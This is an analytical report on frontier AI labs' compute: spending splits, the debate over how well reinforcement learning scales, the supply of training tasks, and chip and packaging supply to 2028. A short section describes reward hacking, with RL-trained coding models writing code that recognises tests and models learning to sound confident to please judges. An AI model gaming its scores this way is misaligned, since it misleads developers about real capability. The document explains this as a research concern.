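Only projections are available for how OpenAI will split its compute spending in 2026. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would be 28% of the total. That share is probably too low, because OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $12.4 billion, and at the 2025 margin, serving those customers would already have cost $8.3 billion.

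Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $9.9 billion in the third. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, according to the amended filing quoted in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If the short-term chips cost 50% more per hour, they would be only about 40% of the chips Anthropic used. When a lab rents expensive short-term chips to keep up with customers, the split in dollars will therefore overstate serving's share of the hardware.

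AI labs' total compute is growing so fast that any breakdown of how they use it goes out of date within a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has since risen about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Regular disclosure would help keep these breakdowns current. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how they allocate compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own allocation from inside the company.

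### Where the research budget goes

A lab tries ideas at small scale before it risks a large run on them. It also generates synthetic data (text that a model writes for another model to learn from) and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much was left for the final runs:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
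|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216m | 12.3% |

The totals come from the sources already described. The cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate, and for most models it starts from the FLOP used in training:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, would take about 11 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed.

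Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI released in the period, from the data centre's hardware because it had better evidence about that than about the training FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs, so the 9.6% figure depends heavily on this one model.

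MiniMax's figure is similarly uncertain because its video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed R&D compute covers only payments to outside suppliers, not the use of its own machines.

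These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the total FLOP is probably higher, because final runs keep their chips busy, whereas experiments crash, wait for fixes, or leave chips idle between jobs. For example, if OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and its other research 15%, the final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 20% of the FLOP. Most of the FLOP would still have gone to something other than the released models.

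Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by looking at what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the question remains open.

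One reason leading labs keep research compute high is that AI now does more of the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, because the extra ideas have to wait until chips are free to test them. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose models make its researchers more productive therefore has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to match. The exponents are assumptions, although he says his main result doesn't depend on that exact equation.

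### How much of a final run is reinforcement learning?

Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then began using RL to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that for OpenAI's first reasoning models, up to the preview of o3 in December 2024, this RL training may have used anywhere from 1% to 30% as much compute as training the model they started from. OpenAI has not confirmed that range. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 reportedly used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

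Whether "as much compute" means FLOP or chip-hours makes a large difference, because RL spends much of its time generating rollouts at low utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, while for RL they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The next table converts between the two measures, assuming 30% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL.

| RL compute relative to pretraining, in FLOP | RL's share of all FLOP | RL's share of chip time |
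|---|---|---|
| 1% (low estimate for the early o-series) | 1% | 3% |
| 30% (high estimate for the early o-series) | 23% | 47% |
| 100% (Grok 4, if the comparison is in FLOP) | 50% | 75% |

If the Grok 4 comparison is in chip-hours, RL accounted for only a quarter of the arithmetic. The same run could be described as 25%, 50% or 75% RL, depending on what the original comparison measured and what the person repeating it wants to know. RL's share of spending equals its share of chip-hours if all the chips cost the same to rent, but it is smaller if the lab generates its rollouts on cheaper chips.

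RL's share of training compute is also harder to compare when a developer starts from a model that someone else pretrained. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. RL can therefore be a large share of Cursor's own training compute but a much smaller share of the total once Moonshot's pretraining is included. A comparison with Grok 4, which xAI pretrained itself, has to use that total.

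The chip counts in the previous section for Olmo 3, Beam and other models show how developers divide an RL run between generating and training, not how much of a lab's total compute the run uses. A run can be 80% generation and still use little of that total.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI had trained each new whole-numbered GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the returns to post-training. By its rough estimate, new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In round numbers, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match $200 million and $2 million with the older methods.

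OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But RL at that size takes more time and more chips, since every rollout runs through the larger model. OpenAI would also have needed to run many more experiments and to get tasks and data it didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

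This account is an outside inference that OpenAI has not confirmed, and lower serving costs may also have played a part. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the next flagship would reverse the drop, because post-training gains that take little extra compute run out as post-training grows. Tripling post-training adds only 2% to a run's total compute when post-training is 1% of the run, but doubles the total when post-training equals pretraining. By one estimate, developers were multiplying post-training compute by ten every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

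The prediction appears to have been right, given the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The cluster sizes and run lengths that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5 imply a range of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit could have doubled the speed and brought GPT-4.5 up to GPT-6 Astra's level, but only if every other guess was also at its maximum. Because the GPT-6 estimate is a single total, it is not possible to tell from it whether RL or pretraining drove the increase.

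GPT-6 Astra's training run was still probably a small part of OpenAI's compute spending. At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 3.5% of a $50 billion compute budget. If half the FLOP went to RL at 10% utilisation, the cost would roughly double to $3.5 billion, or 7%. Both estimates may be too high, because OpenAI probably used newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar.

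### Is inference two-thirds of AI compute?

The common claim that inference now makes up two-thirds of AI compute refers to the whole industry, including the many companies that never train a large model. A bank that uses an open model to read contracts does almost nothing but inference, as does a social network when it ranks posts.

Even if inference takes two-thirds of the world's AI compute, its share at a frontier lab may be lower. At the end of 2025 the five leading labs were using about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 40% of the compute running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install. Suppose the labs devoted 40% of their compute to serving customers. Inference would still be two-thirds of the world total if everyone else devoted 84% of their compute to it, which is quite believable. Applying the two-thirds figure to OpenAI or Anthropic would put research at a third of their compute,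 but their own figures for 2025 suggest 50% to 60%.

Inference could still take up two-thirds of a lab's chip time if inference during training is included. A lab that uses 40% of its chip time for customers and 60% for research would reach two-thirds if it spent a little under half of the research time generating text. It would need chips with plenty of memory bandwidth for most of its work, although most of its compute would still go into the next model.

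## Will reinforcement learning and longer reasoning keep needing more compute?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning will probably keep needing more compute, but with slower growth than in 2024 and 2025. RL compute grew quickly in those years because it started so small that a tenfold increase barely changed the cost of a training run. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole run several times as expensive. Scaling studies suggest that more RL still helps if the developer also uses a stronger pretrained model and new tasks. RL compute will therefore probably grow about as fast as pretraining compute through 2028, or somewhat faster.

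### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for pretraining and 0.1 for RL, or 1.1 in total. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total to 2, only about 1.8 times as much. The next tenfold increase raises RL from 1 unit to 10 and the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. In general, if RL starts at a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

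| RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | Total FLOP grows | Total chip time grows |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 1.3 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 7.8 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times | 9.7 times |

The last column assumes 30% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL, as in the previous section, so each FLOP of RL takes three times as much chip time. A worked estimate in the comments on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* gives nearly the same ratio, with 12% utilisation for generating rollouts from a large model on H200s and about 40% for pretraining. On these figures, RL takes as much chip time as pretraining once it uses a third as many FLOP, so its growth starts to require large amounts of chip time earlier than a FLOP count suggests.

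If half of GPT-6 Astra's FLOP went to RL, training it cost about $3.5 billion at the prices assumed earlier. Ten times as much RL on the same pretrained model would raise the cost to about $27 billion, more than half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

### Toby Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Whether the extra RL is worth its cost depends on how much it improves the model. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the improvement is small. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, an American maths competition for school students. One plots the score against RL compute, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic, and Ord reads each as spanning a hundredfold increase in compute.

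Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 fits this rule, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. By the same rule, ten times as much RL should give the same gain as using about three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds roughly that gap between o1 and o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1.

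He then extends the comparison to pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. Two outside estimates suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by the same rule means a million times as much RL compute. Ord estimates that developers had already scaled RL by roughly that much by October 2025, while at most doubling their total training costs. A second millionfold increase, starting from a model like Grok 4, would need five years of the world's electricity.

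He attributes this to how little RL learns from each FLOP. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token because each one is a correct answer, whereas an RL rollout of many thousands of tokens may get a single score. By his estimate, RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* pointed out that this can't be the whole explanation. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. For the slope to be shallower, RL's efficiency has to fall faster during training than pretraining's does.

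Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. In one of his examples, a reasoning model could use chains of thought about 30 times longer than its base model. He attributes 9 percentage points of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to RL at a fixed reasoning length and 15 to longer reasoning. On a set of practice AIME problems, he attributes 4 points to RL and 45 to longer reasoning.

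This affects chip demand because a lab uses compute for RL once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord concludes that buying more compute will advance AI less than it used to, and that timelines to very capable AI should be longer as a result. He allows for one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL, after which he sees "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Does longer reasoning stay expensive?

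The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at five- to tenfold a year, because developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones, shorten the reasoning, and use better hardware. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

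The trend may be less steep outside benchmarks, where small models trained on a larger model's output tend to be brittle. It also describes old capabilities, so a lab that wants to sell the newest ones still has to supply the long reasoning at the initial price.

In the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that customers won't pay for inference per question to keep growing. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he doubts that most would ever pay more than $10. That leaves room for one tenfold increase in inference per question. After that, it can grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he estimates at about threefold a year. A critic replied that a model able to do longer tasks is worth far more to its users, and Ord accepted that this might hold for some business uses, such as coding.

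The number of chips needed for longer reasoning depends on how much customers spend. If spending stays the same, a lab can afford longer answers only as each token gets cheaper, and it needs no more chips than before. Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026 as customers took up coding agents and other long tasks. This supports the critic on business use but doesn't refute Ord's point about consumers.

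Longer reasoning may also account for less of the gains than it did in 2024. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes an RL run that penalised the model for time spent thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. It then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and improved further. A lab can therefore use RL to make a model cheaper to serve as well as to raise its scores, which gives it a reason to spend on RL even if each gain in ability is small.

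### How good is the evidence on the slope?

Epoch AI advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on the axis, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it made up so little of the training cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made performance rise faster with RL compute since then. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO did, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

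The critic in the discussion objected more fundamentally that RL may unlock tasks the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, so the two may not be interchangeable. He asked whether xAI could get Grok 4's results from the purely pretrained version by letting it run 100 times longer. Ord agreed that RL makes the longer reasoning possible, but said this only confirms that the longer reasoning adds cost at deployment. The critic predicted that the next thousandfold increase in RL would bring at least as much benefit as the last, but even if he is right, it will cost vastly more.

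Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, instead concludes from similar facts that the RL expansion of 2025 to 2027 is a one-time boost on top of pretraining that is still growing. If RL stops contributing once it reaches the scale of pretraining, the boost would put models less than a year ahead of the trend in the length of tasks they can complete. In his view, pretraining had not stalled. GPT-4.5 used only about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, according to the figures in his *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), so a smaller improvement than in earlier generations was to be expected.

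Nesov calculated that the largest training systems were growing about 3.55-fold a year and could continue at that rate until about 2028. After that, he expected money to run short and growth to fall to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper.

Text may also run short. Models that use only a small part of their weights for each token learn best from a great deal of text. Nesov estimates that a model trained with 2026's largest systems would ideally have 400 trillion tokens, and a 2028 model 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text around five times with little loss, which would supply about 200 trillion tokens, half the ideal amount for the 2026 model. If Nesov is right, labs in 2028 will have more compute than they can use well on text alone, and RL is one of the few other uses for it.

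### A saturating curve from 400,000 GPU-hours

The most detailed public evidence on what RL compute buys comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s training models to solve maths problems whose answers a program can check. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of those 1,000 problems 16 times. They then fitted the pass rate to an S-shaped curve:

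pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the researchers' own recipe. At that value, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. On a fixed set of problems, RL can therefore go from very productive to adding almost nothing within a tenfold increase in compute.

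Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. It also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, where they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours of training and predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

To find out what sets the ceiling, the researchers first changed a basic recipe one part at a time. They then combined the best choices and removed each in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

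| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems per batch | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion model | Much higher ceiling; beat the small model's result with a sixth of its RL compute |
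| Continuous generation while training proceeds | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, same total batch | Almost no effect |

Several of the changes that raise the ceiling on RL performance also increase demand for chips. Longer rollouts take more time to generate, and a larger model needs more memory and more pretraining. A lab whose RL gains flatten has ways to get further gains, but most of them require spending more on compute.

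The researchers fitted their curves only to new problems of the kind the models had trained on, mostly in maths, although scores on AIME also rose with compute. They found a similar pattern for a mix of maths and code, but did not study agents that work through many steps. Their largest run was also less than a thousandth the size of GPT-6 Astra's training. Ord's straight lines are compatible with this curve, since the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Beyond the middle, an S-curve flattens while a straight line keeps rising, and OpenAI's charts stop too early to show which happens.

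### What the studies of 2026 add

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the straight line against the S-curve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, once on 48,000 maths problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, where the two were almost impossible to tell apart, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The maths run stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, so a lab can't assume that a curve measured in one field will hold in another.

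The same study bears on whether RL teaches new methods or only makes a model use its existing ones more often. Across 240 problems, the average number of distinct approaches in a sample of answers fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts, though some of those approaches may have been rare before training rather than new. On several maths tests, the trained model did better than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

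If RL mainly sharpens what is already there, a lab should put more of its next budget into pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the best split, using chess because they could afford to repeat the whole of training many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, and ran RL on chess puzzles from checkpoints at several stages. Their main results were these:

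- At a small total budget, pretraining deserved nearly all of the compute. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% of FLOP for a 20-million-parameter model.
- A model that had seen more games before RL also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL.
- Extrapolating across model sizes, the best RL share rose from about 20% to 28%.

Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text also showed the second pattern. At the utilisations assumed above, 28% of FLOP takes about 54% of the chip-hours. The exact shares probably don't carry over to frontier models, which use about a million times as much compute as the largest budget in the extrapolation. The more useful finding is that pretraining makes RL more productive, so a lab that scales up one has a reason to scale up the other.

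*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments to study how to divide RL compute among problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates, which multiply to give the number of rollouts in a run. With a larger budget, making more attempts at each problem improved results, but only up to a point. On the easier problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when the researchers tried up to 2,048. They attribute the limit to using a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Beyond that limit, a lab needs new problems or a better starting model to make good use of more chips.

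### The forecasts against 2026

In the spring of 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that RL was useful beyond a modest amount of training. Such evidence appeared within a year. Khatri's team followed a run for 100,000 GPU-hours, and Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of RL steps. Its accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose. OpenAI's record is further evidence. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Nesov thinks o3 more likely started from the newer GPT-4.1, in which case some of the improvement came from pretraining.

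Leading models kept improving quickly throughout 2026, especially in mathematics and software. This progress doesn't contradict Ord's essay, because he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, not an immediate stall. He later said that his remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he had intended.

The progress of 2026 also can't show whether RL has become cheap to scale, because labs scaled everything at once. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, and GPT-6 Astra probably used several times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. This fits Nesov's description of continued pretraining with RL on top, but we would see the same pattern if RL had kept producing gains by itself. No lab has published how much of the year's gain came from pretraining and how much from RL.

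Delays also make the comparison harder. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* notes, while weighing arguments for faster progress, that a company gets only one or a few attempts at a run of the largest size, often on a new cluster. By the time the company has learned to train well at one scale, it is moving to the next. Some of the gains of 2026 may therefore come from compute that labs bought earlier, and the full effect of the newest clusters may not appear until 2027.

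### The supply of tasks

RL needs tasks that come with a way to score them, and developers have to build most of these, whereas pretraining could start with the text of the internet. By January 2026 more than 35 companies were selling environments for agents to practise in, according to Kourabi and Patel. A copy of a shopping or delivery website for this purpose costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds.

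Software tasks are easier to collect, but most of the code changes they could be built from are unusable. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. It kept those where a test failed before the change and passed after it, and where an automated system could get the old software running. After these and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than one in twenty. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model. Developers can also create tasks by having a model insert bugs into working code.

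Continuing to find tasks of the right difficulty is a bigger obstacle than money. Five hundred websites at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, which is little compared with a training run that costs billions. But a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails, and each round of training increases the number it always solves. ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Beam's training used more than 80 million rollouts, and that many spread across 25,000 tasks would give the model about 3,200 attempts at each.

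More tasks of the same kind may not be enough either. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the data for training agents into tasks, environments and rollouts, and reports that each must be treated separately to predict the results of different budgets. A lab with a million tasks spread over ten environments has a different problem from a lab with a million spread over a thousand. Google may be well placed to build environments because it already owns Gmail, Docs, Maps and other software that rivals have to imitate.

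### Long tasks and slow feedback

Longer tasks increase the compute per rollout and reduce how much the model learns per unit of compute. If a 10,000-token rollout and a million-token rollout both end in a single score, the longer one uses at least 100 times as much compute per score. Kourabi and Patel found that harder tasks also need more attempts before one succeeds, as did the *IsoCompute Playbook* in its experiments.

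Long rollouts limit how many times a lab can update a model in sequence, and money can't easily remove that limit. In three months, or about 2,200 hours, a lab can fit about 6,600 rounds of attempt and update if rollouts take 20 minutes and each round waits for the last. It can fit about 365 rounds with six-hour rollouts and only 13 with week-long ones. Asynchronous training keeps the chips busy by overlapping rounds, but the model still can't learn from a week-long attempt until it ends. Labs can use more chips to run more attempts in parallel, though the *IsoCompute Playbook* results suggest that this stops helping beyond a certain point.

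Scoring intermediate steps would give quicker feedback. Shen and colleagues rewarded their chess models only for a completely correct line of moves. RL made the models better at proposing and choosing moves, but they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. On the hardest puzzles, training sometimes strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured.

### Scores that models learn to game

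RL trains a model to raise its score. If the score is the number of tests that pass, a coding model can raise it by writing code that recognises the tests. If a judge prefers confident answers, the model can learn to sound confident. More training then raises the score without making the model more useful, and a developer who watches only the training curve will keep paying for it.

Even genuine scores can mislead, though less seriously. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the model kept improving on held-out problems from the same collection as its training problems after it had stopped improving on other maths tests. A lab has to test its RL-trained models on tasks unlike the training tasks to know whether another tenfold increase in compute is worth buying.

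Better scoring takes compute too. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that checking only whether the final answer is right takes little compute but gives the model little information. Using models to judge each step requires additional inference. Suppose a judge as large as the model being trained writes 1,000 tokens at each of five points in a 10,000-token rollout. That adds 50% more generated tokens, not counting the compute the judge needs to read its input. Weak scoring could limit RL by making further training pointless, but improving it raises demand for inference chips.

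### Three paths to 2028

The following table illustrates these arguments with numbers for a single lab. It assumes that at the end of 2026 RL and pretraining use equal FLOP, a FLOP of RL takes three times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, and the final training run takes 7% of the lab's compute. It also assumes that pretraining compute and the lab's total compute both triple each year, and that utilisation stays constant. None of these figures is a measurement.

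| Path | RL compute by end of 2028 | Chip time of the final run | RL's share of that chip time | Final run's share of the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL levels off | Unchanged | 3 times | 25% | 2% |
| RL grows with pretraining | 9 times | 9 times | 75% | 7% |
| RL outgrows pretraining | 25 times | 21 times | 89% | 16% |

RL compute would level off if labs ran out of suitable tasks or could no longer trust how those tasks were scored. This seems the least likely path, because a growing industry supplies labs with tasks, and when performance flattens, a larger model or longer rollouts can usually get it rising again. If RL compute did level off, labs would want large clusters with fast arithmetic and fast networks for pretraining, and could use most of the chips that generate rollouts to serve customers instead. Total demand for chips would not necessarily fall, because models would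 still have to reason at length for users.

If RL grows with pretraining, labs will need both kinds of capacity in roughly today's proportions. A larger pretrained model makes RL more productive, but each rollout takes more compute, so labs need more chips for generation, and those chips need more memory. Racks that join dozens of chips into one scale-up domain would be in demand for both training and serving, and older eight-chip servers would be useful mainly for smaller models. The evidence fits this path best. Shen's results favour growing RL and pretraining together, and the cost of each further tenfold increase in RL compute now discourages labs from scaling RL alone.

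RL could still outgrow pretraining if text runs short, or if models can learn the most valuable skills only by practice. One such skill may be running a company's software for days at a time, since little existing text records how to do it. In the table's path, RL grows fivefold a year, well below its 2025 pace, yet the final run's share of the lab's compute still more than doubles. Nearly all the added chips would generate rollouts, so they could be spread across many sites, and memory bandwidth would matter more than peak arithmetic speed. The same chips would be the best suited to serving customers, so a lab short of capacity would have to choose, hour by hour, between serving its users and training its next model.

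## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

The computing power of all the AI chips ever sold will probably at least double in 2027, from about 50 million H100e to between 100 and 135 million. Memory seems to be the scarcest part at the end of 2026, and TSMC's advanced packaging is also in short supply. Growth in 2028 is less certain, because TSMC's known plans have packaging capacity growing more slowly that year and a data centre due to open in 2028 needs to have its land and power by now.

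### From silicon to a running data centre

TSMC prints processors on discs of silicon called wafers, while memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins a processor to its HBM. A substrate, a small and very dense circuit board, then connects the package to the rest of the server. Server makers assemble the racks, and the racks need a building with power and cooling.

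| Step | State in late 2026 | Lead time for more | Expansion to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's newest lines are short of capacity | Usually two years or more for a new factory | Mostly from factories already under way |
| HBM | Short, with prices rising | Nvidia orders years ahead | Nvidia is pressing all three makers to add capacity |
| Advanced packaging | About 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC | 7–9 months for equipment | At least 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 by 2028 |
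| Substrates | Nvidia is signing multiyear agreements | Nearly two years from agreement to full output | One supplier plans over 3.5 times its current capacity for Nvidia |
| Server assembly | Buyers wait from two weeks to a year | Varies by model and maker | Foxconn is expanding its work for Nvidia |
| Buildings and power | Smaller AI clouds expect 8 GW by year-end, up from 3 GW | Two to three years | A 4.25 GW site in Ohio starts to open in 2028 |

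AI chips compete with phone chips for wafers made with TSMC's two newest processes, 3nm and 2nm. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that both processes were short of capacity in September 2026 and that Nvidia and Apple held the largest shares. TSMC can move capacity between customers much faster than it can build a factory, so for most of the period to 2028, the number of wafers for AI depends on plants that already exist or are under construction, and on how much of their output Apple and others give up.

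### Packaging

TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places a processor and its HBM side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC was also considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

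TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity has nonetheless grown quickly. Equipment makers put it at just over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. TSMC had planned for 110,000 by the end of 2026 but is passing 130,000. Builders at its new plants are working almost around the clock.

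Estimates for the next two years differ. The same equipment makers expect at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. The equipment could also arrive late. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that delivery takes at least seven to nine months and that in July TSMC had still not told suppliers who would get the orders.

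These figures give a rough forecast of how many wafers TSMC can package in a year. If capacity rises steadily between year-ends, it averages about 100,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 165,000 to 195,000 in 2027, an increase of 65% to 95%. In 2028 the increase is only 33% to 39% under either estimate. TSMC could still raise its plans, as it did for 2026.

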